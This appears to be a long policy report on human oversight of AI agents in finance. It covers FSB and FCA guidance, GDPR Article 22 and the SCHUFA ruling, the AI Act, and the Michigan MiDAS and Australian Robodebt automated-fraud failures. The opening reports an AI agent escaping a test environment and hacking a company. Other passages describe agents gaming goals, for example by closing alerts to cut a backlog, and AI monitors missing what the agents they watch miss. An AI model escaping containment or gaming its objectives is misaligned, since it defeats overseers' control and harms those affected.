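The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that policymakers were by then more worried about AI systems that get around safeguards, partly because an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the final text, the FSB describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval.

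The draft had already recommended approval at suitable checkpoints, so the change is in emphasis and precision. If the agent has to judge whether its next step is risky enough to trigger approval, the control depends on the judgement it is supposed to check. A bank can avoid this by basing triggers on facts that a separate program can read, such as a payee the customer has never paid before, a change of address in the past week, or an instruction that affects more than ten accounts.

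The final text also dropped the June draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now says that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For instance, an agent told to reduce the backlog of alerts might do so by closing them. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts.

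The comparison with employees was partly useful. Like a new clerk, an agent needs an identity, limited permissions and a manager who answers for it. But many controls on staff rely on things an agent lacks, such as a salary, a career and a fear of dismissal. Banks also divide sensitive work between employees, assuming that two people will not make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. Two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake, so dividing the work between them gives less protection.

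None of the 12 practices is binding, and DIGIT describes them as a flexible framework that institutions can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, told the FSB during the consultation that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. It asked for a principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral approach. It also welcomed the FSB's point that not adopting AI can create risks, such as weaker fraud detection.

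The payment calculation partly supports the industry, because the right approval threshold depends on a bank's own error, catch and recovery rates. A single figure would be too low for some banks and too high for others. But trading rules combine principles with specific numbers, such as requiring alerts within five seconds, so supervisors can quickly see whether a firm complies. A reasonable compromise would let each bank set its own threshold but require it to show the measurements behind it.

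### Where British rules come under strain

The Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), is the most detailed British assessment. It considers how well five parts of the regulatory framework would work at each autonomy level. Its judgements are forecasts based on 140 written submissions and many meetings.

| Part of the framework | Purpose | Becomes more complex from | Main pressure point from |
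|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Makes named people accountable | Approver | Observer |
| Consumer Duty | Requires good outcomes for retail customers | Approver | Observer |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Defines which recommendations need authorisation | Consultant | Approver |
| Regulatory perimeter | Defines which activities need authorisation | Collaborator | Approver |
| Operational resilience | Keeps important services running | Operator | Approver |

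The rules on accountability and outcomes work well as long as a person makes the decisions. They become harder to apply when a person only approves what an agent has prepared, and much harder when a person only observes. The other three become harder to apply even earlier, because many banks depend on the same few AI suppliers even if each bank uses the technology only as a tool, and because a general-purpose chatbot can influence what people do with their money without being a regulated firm.

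Mills concludes that the framework is sound and that full autonomy is unlikely to fit well with it or with what the British public will accept. The firms that took part asked for clearer guidance on what managers whose departments run agents are expected to do under the existing accountability rules, rather than for different rules.

### Can a manager answer for what nobody foresaw?

Under the Senior Managers Regime, each important area of a financial firm has a named senior manager, whose duties the firm records in a formal statement. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. The FCA can fine managers who fail to do so, or ban them from the industry.

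Managers could object that it is unfair to hold them accountable for failures they could neither foresee nor control. An agent built on a language model can fail in ways its developers did not predict, and the manager may have bought it from a supplier who reveals little about how it works. Mills sees a potential gap in accountability as systems become more opaque, because the regulator may struggle to identify who was actually responsible and the named manager may be unable to exercise meaningful control.

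The regime already addresses part of this objection, because a manager's own liability depends on their conduct, although the firm remains responsible whatever the manager knew. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. It assesses how the manager tested, limited and monitored the agent, and how quickly they reacted when something went wrong.

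A manager also needs much less foresight than the objection assumes. Anyone can predict that an agent will sometimes confuse customers who share a name, even though nobody can predict which customers or when, so the manager can require a match on date of birth before the agent closes an account. The manager cannot control each sentence that the model produces, but does control whether the agent can close accounts, how many it can close in a day, and who can stop it. If the manager has no control even over those things, the mistake was to deploy the agent.

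Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England argued in a speech on 11 November 2026 that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that the person or system doing the work has different aims from the person who delegated it. Bank directors, for example, have always been accountable for traders whose thinking they could not observe. According to The Legal 500, Hall called for governance, transparency and accountability but not for new regulations.

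The standard of reasonable steps depends partly on what other firms do. The Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents in the October survey relied on suppliers' assurances and contract terms for their most important third-party systems. Lewis Silkin adds that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. If nearly every bank accepts a supplier's word, a manager who does so looks reasonable, and the rule may excuse everyone for the same failure. The regulator can prevent this only if it is willing to find a common practice unreasonable.

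A manager can meet a stricter standard without understanding a model's inner workings. A bank can test a purchased agent on its own old cases and withhold any powers the bank has not tested. The survey suggests that firms are weakest after launch. Most reported human approval and reviews before launch, but far fewer reported regular monitoring and review afterwards.

Personal accountability can also lead to bad decisions. A manager who fears a ban may add an approver to every process to get a signature on file, even when the approver has two minutes per case. The signature protects the manager and shifts the blame to a junior employee. Green makes the same objection to oversight rules in government. To avoid this, the FCA would have to treat the reviewers' measured catch rate as evidence of reasonable steps, and give little weight to whether a reviewer exists.

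### What the FCA has told firms

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, including 20 short case studies. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples create no new requirements. The FCA found that firms using AI safely define clearly when a person must step in, and have senior managers who question how the firm handles AI risks.

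The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a good example in which a firm keeps an up-to-date list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, and its chatbot uses the list to pass such customers to human advisers. Because this escalation rule uses observable signs, the firm can test it without relying on the chatbot's confidence. The rule still misses people who show none of the listed signs, so the list needs regular additions. Another firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before launch. Some firms did worse, adding governance only after launch or not adapting their monitoring when their systems changed.

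The examples are not binding, but they will probably influence what counts as a reasonable step, because managers can no longer easily claim that the risks were unknown. The FCA also wants its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses are particularly useful with agents, because when an approver stops a wrong £50,000 payment, other banks that use the same model learn that it can make that mistake.

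In November the FCA added a web page on AI agents in finance, which covers customers who use their own agents to deal with a bank. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the bank then has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on.

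Customers' AI agents could weaken a safeguard that banks rely on. When a payment looks suspicious, a bank often asks the customer to confirm it, expecting them to notice a payment they did not intend. If the customer's agent answers the message, the confirmation comes from the same system that may have made the error. A bank could require customers to confirm unusual payments personally, for instance with a fingerprint on their phone, but this would make the agent less convenient to use.

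According to The Legal 500, the FCA and the UK regulators for competition, data protection and communications said in a joint statement on 30 October 2026 that an organisation that deploys an AI agent must still meet every requirement that applies to it. Mills warns, however, that consent given once may not be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions over a long time, and that harm may occur before the customer notices.

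### American and Singaporean approaches

British banks told the Bank of England in late 2025 that agents do not fit well into the older rules on models. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings, for large international banks, other British banks and insurers. Traditionally, a bank approves a model by examining how its inputs lead to its outputs. Participants said this was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They also said that agents challenged the idea of keeping a person in the loop.

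The participants stood to benefit from lighter checks, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their point about examining models is still sound, because a bank can observe how often an agent closes the wrong alert without being able to trace why. It is weaker as an argument against human approval, because a bank that cannot validate an agent's workings before launch has more reason to require approval for consequential steps until it has measured results.

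For now, American supervisors exclude agentic AI from their guidance SR 26-2 of April 2026. Banks in the United States therefore have more freedom to design their own controls, but they have no official list of steps to point to after something goes wrong. Their other duties, such as reporting suspicious transactions, still apply when an agent does the work.

Singapore has gone further in naming the actions that a person should approve. The IMDA framework, which applies across industries, reserves irreversible actions such as payments for human approval. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions, which cover AI agents. A bank that operates in London, New York and Singapore faces British rules that hold named managers to account, American guidance that excludes agents, and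 Singaporean guidance that bases the need for human approval on the type of action.

Participants in the roundtables said that differences between countries' rules raised compliance costs, slowed adoption and kept firms from using the same system across borders. Firms could design for the strictest country. This is easier for approval points than for most other rules, since an agent that stops for approval before each large payment in Singapore can do the same elsewhere.

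### AI that monitors AI

Both firms and regulators expect to use AI to supervise agents, because people cannot review everything that many agents do. In its draft, the FSB accepts that monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI, but says that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable. Supervisors are also preparing, and in May 2026 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit, which GFMA cited in its response to the FSB.

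The FCA is building its own agents. One, a "market first responder", will help it supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, according to The Paypers. The FCA is also developing tools to oversee 60,000 firms whose money-laundering controls it will start supervising in 2028. Mills recommends AI-enabled supervision because some risks are visible only across many firms, such as a fault in a model that dozens of banks use.

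A monitor that uses the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same problems they do. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, as did 48% of the regulators. A bank and its supervisor could therefore overlook the same unusual pattern of payments. Using a different supplier for the monitor reduces this risk but does not remove it.

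Simple rules are a useful complement because they do not depend on any model. For example, a program can stop an agent once it has closed 20 accounts in a day. This does not check whether the closures were justified, but it limits how many customers lose their accounts before a person investigates.

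## Credit scores and the law on solely automated decisions

Financial supervisors mostly advise banks on when a person should approve an agent's actions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets a binding rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

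Lenders often buy a credit score from another company and then make the lending decision themselves. If only the lender's decision counts under Article 22, the article never applies to the company that calculates the score, however closely lenders follow it.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks how likely a person is to repay a loan. It places the person in a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to calculate a probability, called the score. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

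OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

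In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and software alone had produced the score. The effects were significant because, according to the referring court in Wiesbaden, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

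The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether German law provided an exception. They had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the German statute regulates how firms use scores, not how scoring companies produce them.

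### When a person's approval does not count

The Court treated the score as a decision in its own right, so a later signature at the bank could not take the score outside Article 22. The Court did not find that the bank's employees were rubber-stamping. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a Law360 commentary, concludes that human involvement did not help where banks followed the score almost every time.

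The gap that worried the Court arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the credit, whereas a bank that runs its own AI agent can explain it. But guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 lead to a similar result for a single organisation. Under these guidelines, a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer-generated profile without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A supervised agent can therefore take solely automated decisions in law, even if a person approves every refusal.

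The judgment gives no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the law on solely automated decisions to apply. A high rate of agreement between officers and the agent does not prove that officers defer to it, because the agent may simply be rarely wrong. To show that its officers really decide, a lender needs better evidence, such as how many planted errors they catch, how long they spend on each case and whether they see the applicant's documents or only the agent's summary.

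### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court reads it as a prohibition in principle. An institution that takes such decisions without meeting one of three exceptions breaks the law, even if nobody invokes the right or complains.

| Exception | For a loan application | For a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | Possible, if the lender can show that automation is necessary | Not available, because there is no contract |
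| EU or national law authorises it, with suitable safeguards | Depends on the country | The usual route |
| The person gives explicit consent | Possible, if refusing consent has no penalty | Doubtful, because few claimants can afford to refuse |

An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a statute authorising the decision must provide the same three rights. The statute must also require sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. A parliament therefore cannot let a benefit agency automate its refusals without providing these safeguards. German law on automatic tax assessments is one attempt at such a statute.

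Even when an exception applies, Article 22 bars solely automated decisions from using sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This limit matters more for AI agents than for traditional scores. SCHUFA's score used a defined list of characteristics, but an agent that reads three months of bank statements will find pharmacy bills, union dues and donations to a mosque or church, and the lender can hardly prove that a language model did not use them. It is safer to have a separate program remove such entries before the agent receives the file.

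### What explanation the applicant can demand

OQ's case established that a scoring company can owe an explanation, and an Austrian case settled what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

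In 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically deny customers access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

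For a simple score, the lender can calculate the explanation exactly. If an applicant has a score *S*, the pass mark is *T*, and each unit of some factor adds *w* points, the applicant needed (*T* − *S*)/*w* more units. If the score is 580, the pass mark is 600 and each €100 of monthly income adds four points, an extra €500 a month would have been enough.

An agent built on a language model has no such formula, and its stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*). The lender can test an explanation by running the file repeatedly, with and without an extra €500 of income. If the agent refuses the original application in all 20 runs and approves the changed one in all 20, the explanation holds. If it approves the changed one in only 13 of 20, the lender cannot truthfully tell the applicant that €500 more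 would have secured the loan, and the original refusal may also have been partly chance. A lender can avoid the problem by having the agent collect and check the data and leaving the decision to a fixed scorecard.

In American law, a lender's duty to explain a refusal of credit does not depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards does not satisfy the rule. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main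 factors behind it. An applicant in OQ's position would have learned more, and sooner, than she did in Germany, but these federal laws would not have given her a right to have a person reconsider the application.

The EU has since moved towards the American approach for loans. Its 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, put their own case and request a review, even if an employee made the final decision. Lenders therefore gain less from arguing that a human made the decision on a consumer loan.

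### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that uses a general-purpose agent to assess borrowers becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's heavier duties.

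Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although research suggests awareness alone does little to reduce it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, which gives the institution part of an audit trail.

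The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure the input data it controls are relevant. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the system's likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

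Institutions have to check compliance with the AI Act and the GDPR separately. The AI Act does not require a person to approve each credit decision, so a fully autonomous loan agent could satisfy Article 14 of the Act if a trained supervisor watched it and could stop it. The same agent could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody took part in the refusals. A bank whose officers decided every case independently could satisfy Article 22 but breach the AI Act if the software they consulted kept no logs.

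Reed and colleagues doubt that rules of this kind suit agents, because regulation assumes that an organisation knows the risks of its activities and can control them. A bank may not know where an agent's underlying model tends to fail, and the model's developer may not know how the bank will use it. They propose keeping the bank primarily responsible while also giving regulators some authority over the suppliers. The AI Act partly does this by placing duties on providers. These duties help less when a weakness appears only after the bank connects the model to its own records, since no supplier could have described it in the instructions.

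The duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the change on 29 June 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, records that the May agreement behind the change also set the start date for the duty to tell people about the system.

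The AI Act mostly does not apply to systems on the market before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. This exemption gives lenders a reason to launch early, but the GDPR's Article 22 and right to an explanation already apply to loan agents.

### Britain's change and the EU's proposal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has now loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026, that permit most solely automated decisions with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction remains, broadly, for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender can therefore let an agent refuse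 loans without showing that automation is necessary for the contract, if it has another lawful ground for using the data.

The British act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, which British courts may consider but need not follow. The definition matters much less in Britain, however, because organisations can usually keep making solely automated decisions if they offer safeguards.

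The Commission proposed the EU's own reform on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The reform concerns the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A person could in principle assess almost any loan application. The Commission wants to make clear that an institution may use the exception even when a person could have taken the decision.

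The member states have wavered on whether to change Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council compromise that seemed to remove the changes to the article's structure. By June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) included the clarification about human alternatives. Under that draft, institutions should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

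The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks would have to wait until the European Parliament had settled its own position. Two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft report in June (CENTR, *EU policy update June 2026*, 2026). Article 22 applies unchanged until the two institutions agree.

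### Should the law be looser?

Supporters of the change argue that the strict reading of "necessary" makes the contract exception nearly useless. The guidelines accept that a very large volume of applications can make automation necessary, but a medium-sized lender cannot tell in advance whether its volume is large enough. Some lenders therefore keep an employee in the process only for legal safety. If that employee approves everything the software decides, the applicant waits longer and is no better protected. Letting the software decide and making it easy to appeal would be more honest.

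Barczentewicz (2026), a law professor who wants a more ambitious reform, argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council is cutting back the changes to the law itself and adding explanatory text. That would leave more of the interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform.

EDRi (2026) replies that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards, and that the Commission's version turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a permission. Unlike a right to contest a decision, a prohibition protects people who never complain. HMRC's Child Benefit claimants had a right to respond, but those who missed the letter still lost their payments.

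Whether prior review or later contesting corrects more wrongful refusals depends on how many errors officers catch and how many applicants ask for a review. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent wrongly refuses 200 applicants. If officers check every refusal beforehand and catch 44% of the errors, as the experts in EduPanel did, they spare 88 people. If nobody checks beforehand, a quarter of the 200 ask for a review, and reviewers overturn 70% of those refusals, then 35 people eventually get their loan. Contesting would match prior review only if about 63% of the wrongly refused applicants asked. But if officers catch only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused planted commands, prior review spares 27 people, fewer than the 35 helped by contesting.

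Loosening the rule therefore harms applicants most where human review works well and little where it is a formality. Review on request also has an advantage that the calculation leaves out: the applicant can supply evidence the officer would never have seen, such as a missing payslip. But the people least likely to ask may be those with the least time, confidence or command of the language. A reform could account for both by letting an institution drop prior review only after it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch and how many applicants use the right to contest. Neither the British act nor the EU proposal requires such measurements.

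The EU change is also narrower than one would expect from the argument about it. It would mainly affect private firms such as lenders and insurers, because benefit agencies and tax offices would still need a statute. People would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest decisions.

### A loan agent, step by step

If an EU bank's agent collects an applicant's documents, assesses the application and sends the refusal without human approval at any step, legal duties arise at different points in the process.

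| Step | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Application opens | Tell the applicant that software will decide, how it broadly works and what the consequences are | Now |
| Agent collects documents | Gather only relevant and accurate data; keep sensitive data out of the assessment | Now |
| Agent assesses the application | Have a valid exception under Article 22, or a person who really decides | Now |
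| Agent assesses the application | Keep logs; have trained staff who can override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Agent sends the refusal | Make it possible to reach a person, put a case and contest the decision | Now |
| Applicant asks why | Explain which data counted and how they affected the result | Now |

The assessment is the decisive step. If the bank has an officer approve the letter just before it goes out, and the officer sees only the agent's conclusion, the outcome still depends strongly on the agent and the bank still needs an exception. To avoid needing one, the bank has to involve the officer earlier, with access to the documents and enough time to reach a different conclusion.

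If the agent also buys a score from a company like SCHUFA and relies on it heavily, the score counts as a second automated decision, and the scoring company owes an explanation too. The bank should set a deadline for this explanation in its contract with the company, or it may be unable to answer a customer it has refused.

Collecting documents carries lighter duties if the bank keeps it separate from evaluating the applicant. The AI Act does not treat a system as high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people. An agent that fetches payslips and checks that every page is present could qualify for this exemption. If it also labels an applicant as unreliable because a document arrived late, it is evaluating the person, and the exemption no longer applies.

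The bank could also let the agent approve loans alone and send every proposed refusal to an officer. Officers would then review fewer cases and focus on the applicants with most to lose. Approvals can still harm borrowers who cannot afford the loan, so the bank needs fixed affordability limits that the agent cannot override. Approvals also have legal effects, so the bank still needs an exception to automate them. The contract exception is easier to defend for approvals than for refusals, because the applicant asked for the loan and receives it at once.

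## Automated fraud findings and debts in Michigan and Australia

Public agencies in Michigan and Australia used software to accuse people of fraud, or to demand money from them, over benefits they had often received years earlier. Unlike loan applicants, these people might not know a decision was coming, and some first heard of it from a debt collector. Both systems were programs that applied fixed rules to wage records, not AI agents, and anyone could have found the main flaw in each by hand. But both agencies let software make harmful decisions about individuals tens of thousands of times, and no official reviewed most of them.

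### How Michigan's program found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The program compared the earnings claimants declared with the wages employers reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. It ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and also searched claims from as far back as 2007, as Government Technology reports.

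Honest people could easily declare income that didn't match their employer's records. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker who was paid every two weeks but had to declare her income weekly. She halved each payment, while her employer reported what she earned each week. If she earned $120 one week and $240 the next, she would have declared $180 for each, so both weekly figures would have been wrong even though the total was right. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

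The agency's own method caused many more mismatches. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread the sum evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 in every week of the quarter, including the nine weeks in which they truthfully declared no earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the use of these averages as proof that a claimant had worked in a given week.

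Fraud also requires intent, which wage figures cannot show. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, usually through their online accounts with the agency, and recorded a finding of fraud if it did not receive a satisfactory answer within ten days. Many people had stopped checking those accounts because they were no longer claiming benefits. State auditors found in 2016 that the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

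Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpaid amount, plus interest, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency collected by taking money from people's pay and tax refunds. Plaintiffs in the class action described by State of Michigan (2022) argued that it did so without due process.

### What the state found when it checked

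In December 2016 the agency published a partial review of 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and found that 93% were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported this figure, which most accounts of MiDAS still quote. The full review, published in August 2017, covered every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings in which an official took part.

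| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

In most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for overpayments was lower. The agency also reversed findings when an employer could not supply week-by-week wages, so some people whose findings were reversed may have committed fraud.

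At an error rate of 85%, a random sample of three computer findings would have included at least one wrong accusation 99.7% of the time. The agency could have discovered the problem without a large trial by checking a few findings against evidence other than the program's own figures.

The table seems to show that adding a person cut the error rate by about half, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. MiDAS passed only some cases to investigators, perhaps because those cases came with more evidence. If 85% of the cases it passed on were also wrong, investigators would have had to drop about 86% of the false accusations and none of the true ones to bring the share of wrong cases down to 44%. Reviewers in experiments rarely do that well. If investigators instead caught 44% of the errors, like the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos, then about 58% of the cases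 they received were wrong.

The review does not show how well the investigators did, because it counted only the accusations they upheld and nobody published how many they had dropped. The boundary between the groups was also unclear. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 findings with some staff involvement, but in August it counted 22,589.

By May the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the findings that had involved staff and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Without the averaging errors, about 13% of the findings would have been wrong instead of 47.5%. More time or better attention would not have helped investigators much with averaging, because the agency accepted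 it as evidence, and officials applying the same faulty rule as the computer would reach the same result.

The agency counted only 4,955 fraud findings that went through appeals, about 7% of the total. Even if all of them were wrong, only about one wrong finding in ten reached an appeal. The earlier loan example assumed that a quarter of wrongly refused applicants would ask for a review, which seems high compared with Michigan's rate. State auditors found that only 8% of appeals left the fraud finding intact, so people who appealed usually won.

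### Eight years in court

In August 2015 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer, and in early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make that change permanent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had moved the agency's director to "special projects". The agency began refunding $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed.

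Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in a state court in 2015 on behalf of everyone it had wrongly accused. The state fought the case up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The parties then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

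*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that only about 3,000 people shared the settlement. That comes to about $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had first estimated that the computer's findings affected more than 40,000 people, but earlier Michigan Supreme Court rulings had limited who could claim. At a hearing on the settlement, a woman whose claim had failed objected to it, and the judge congratulated the lawyers on full compensation for the people they had been able to represent (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

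The agency faced another dispute over notices after MiDAS. In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement with people who alleged that it had clawed back their pandemic benefits without notice, according to Ferguson's *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (2025).

### How Australia turned a yearly income into a debt

Australia made nearly the same mistake, but spread income over a longer period. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover overpaid social security. Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only what each employer had paid over a period, often the full tax year. The department's program divided that sum evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with the income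 the person had declared.

A hypothetical casual worker earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of steady work. She has no work in the other 13 and claims a benefit of A$600 for each of them. In this simplified example, she can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
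|---|---|---|
| What she earned, per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the program assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | She made no claim | A$175 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The program concludes that the department overpaid her by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,525 in all. The department then adds a 10% penalty, which brings her debt to about A$6,078. In general, if a person earns *Y* over *n* fortnights and claims benefit in *k* fortnights without any income, the false debt before the penalty is

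*k* × *t* × (*Y*/*n* − *F*),

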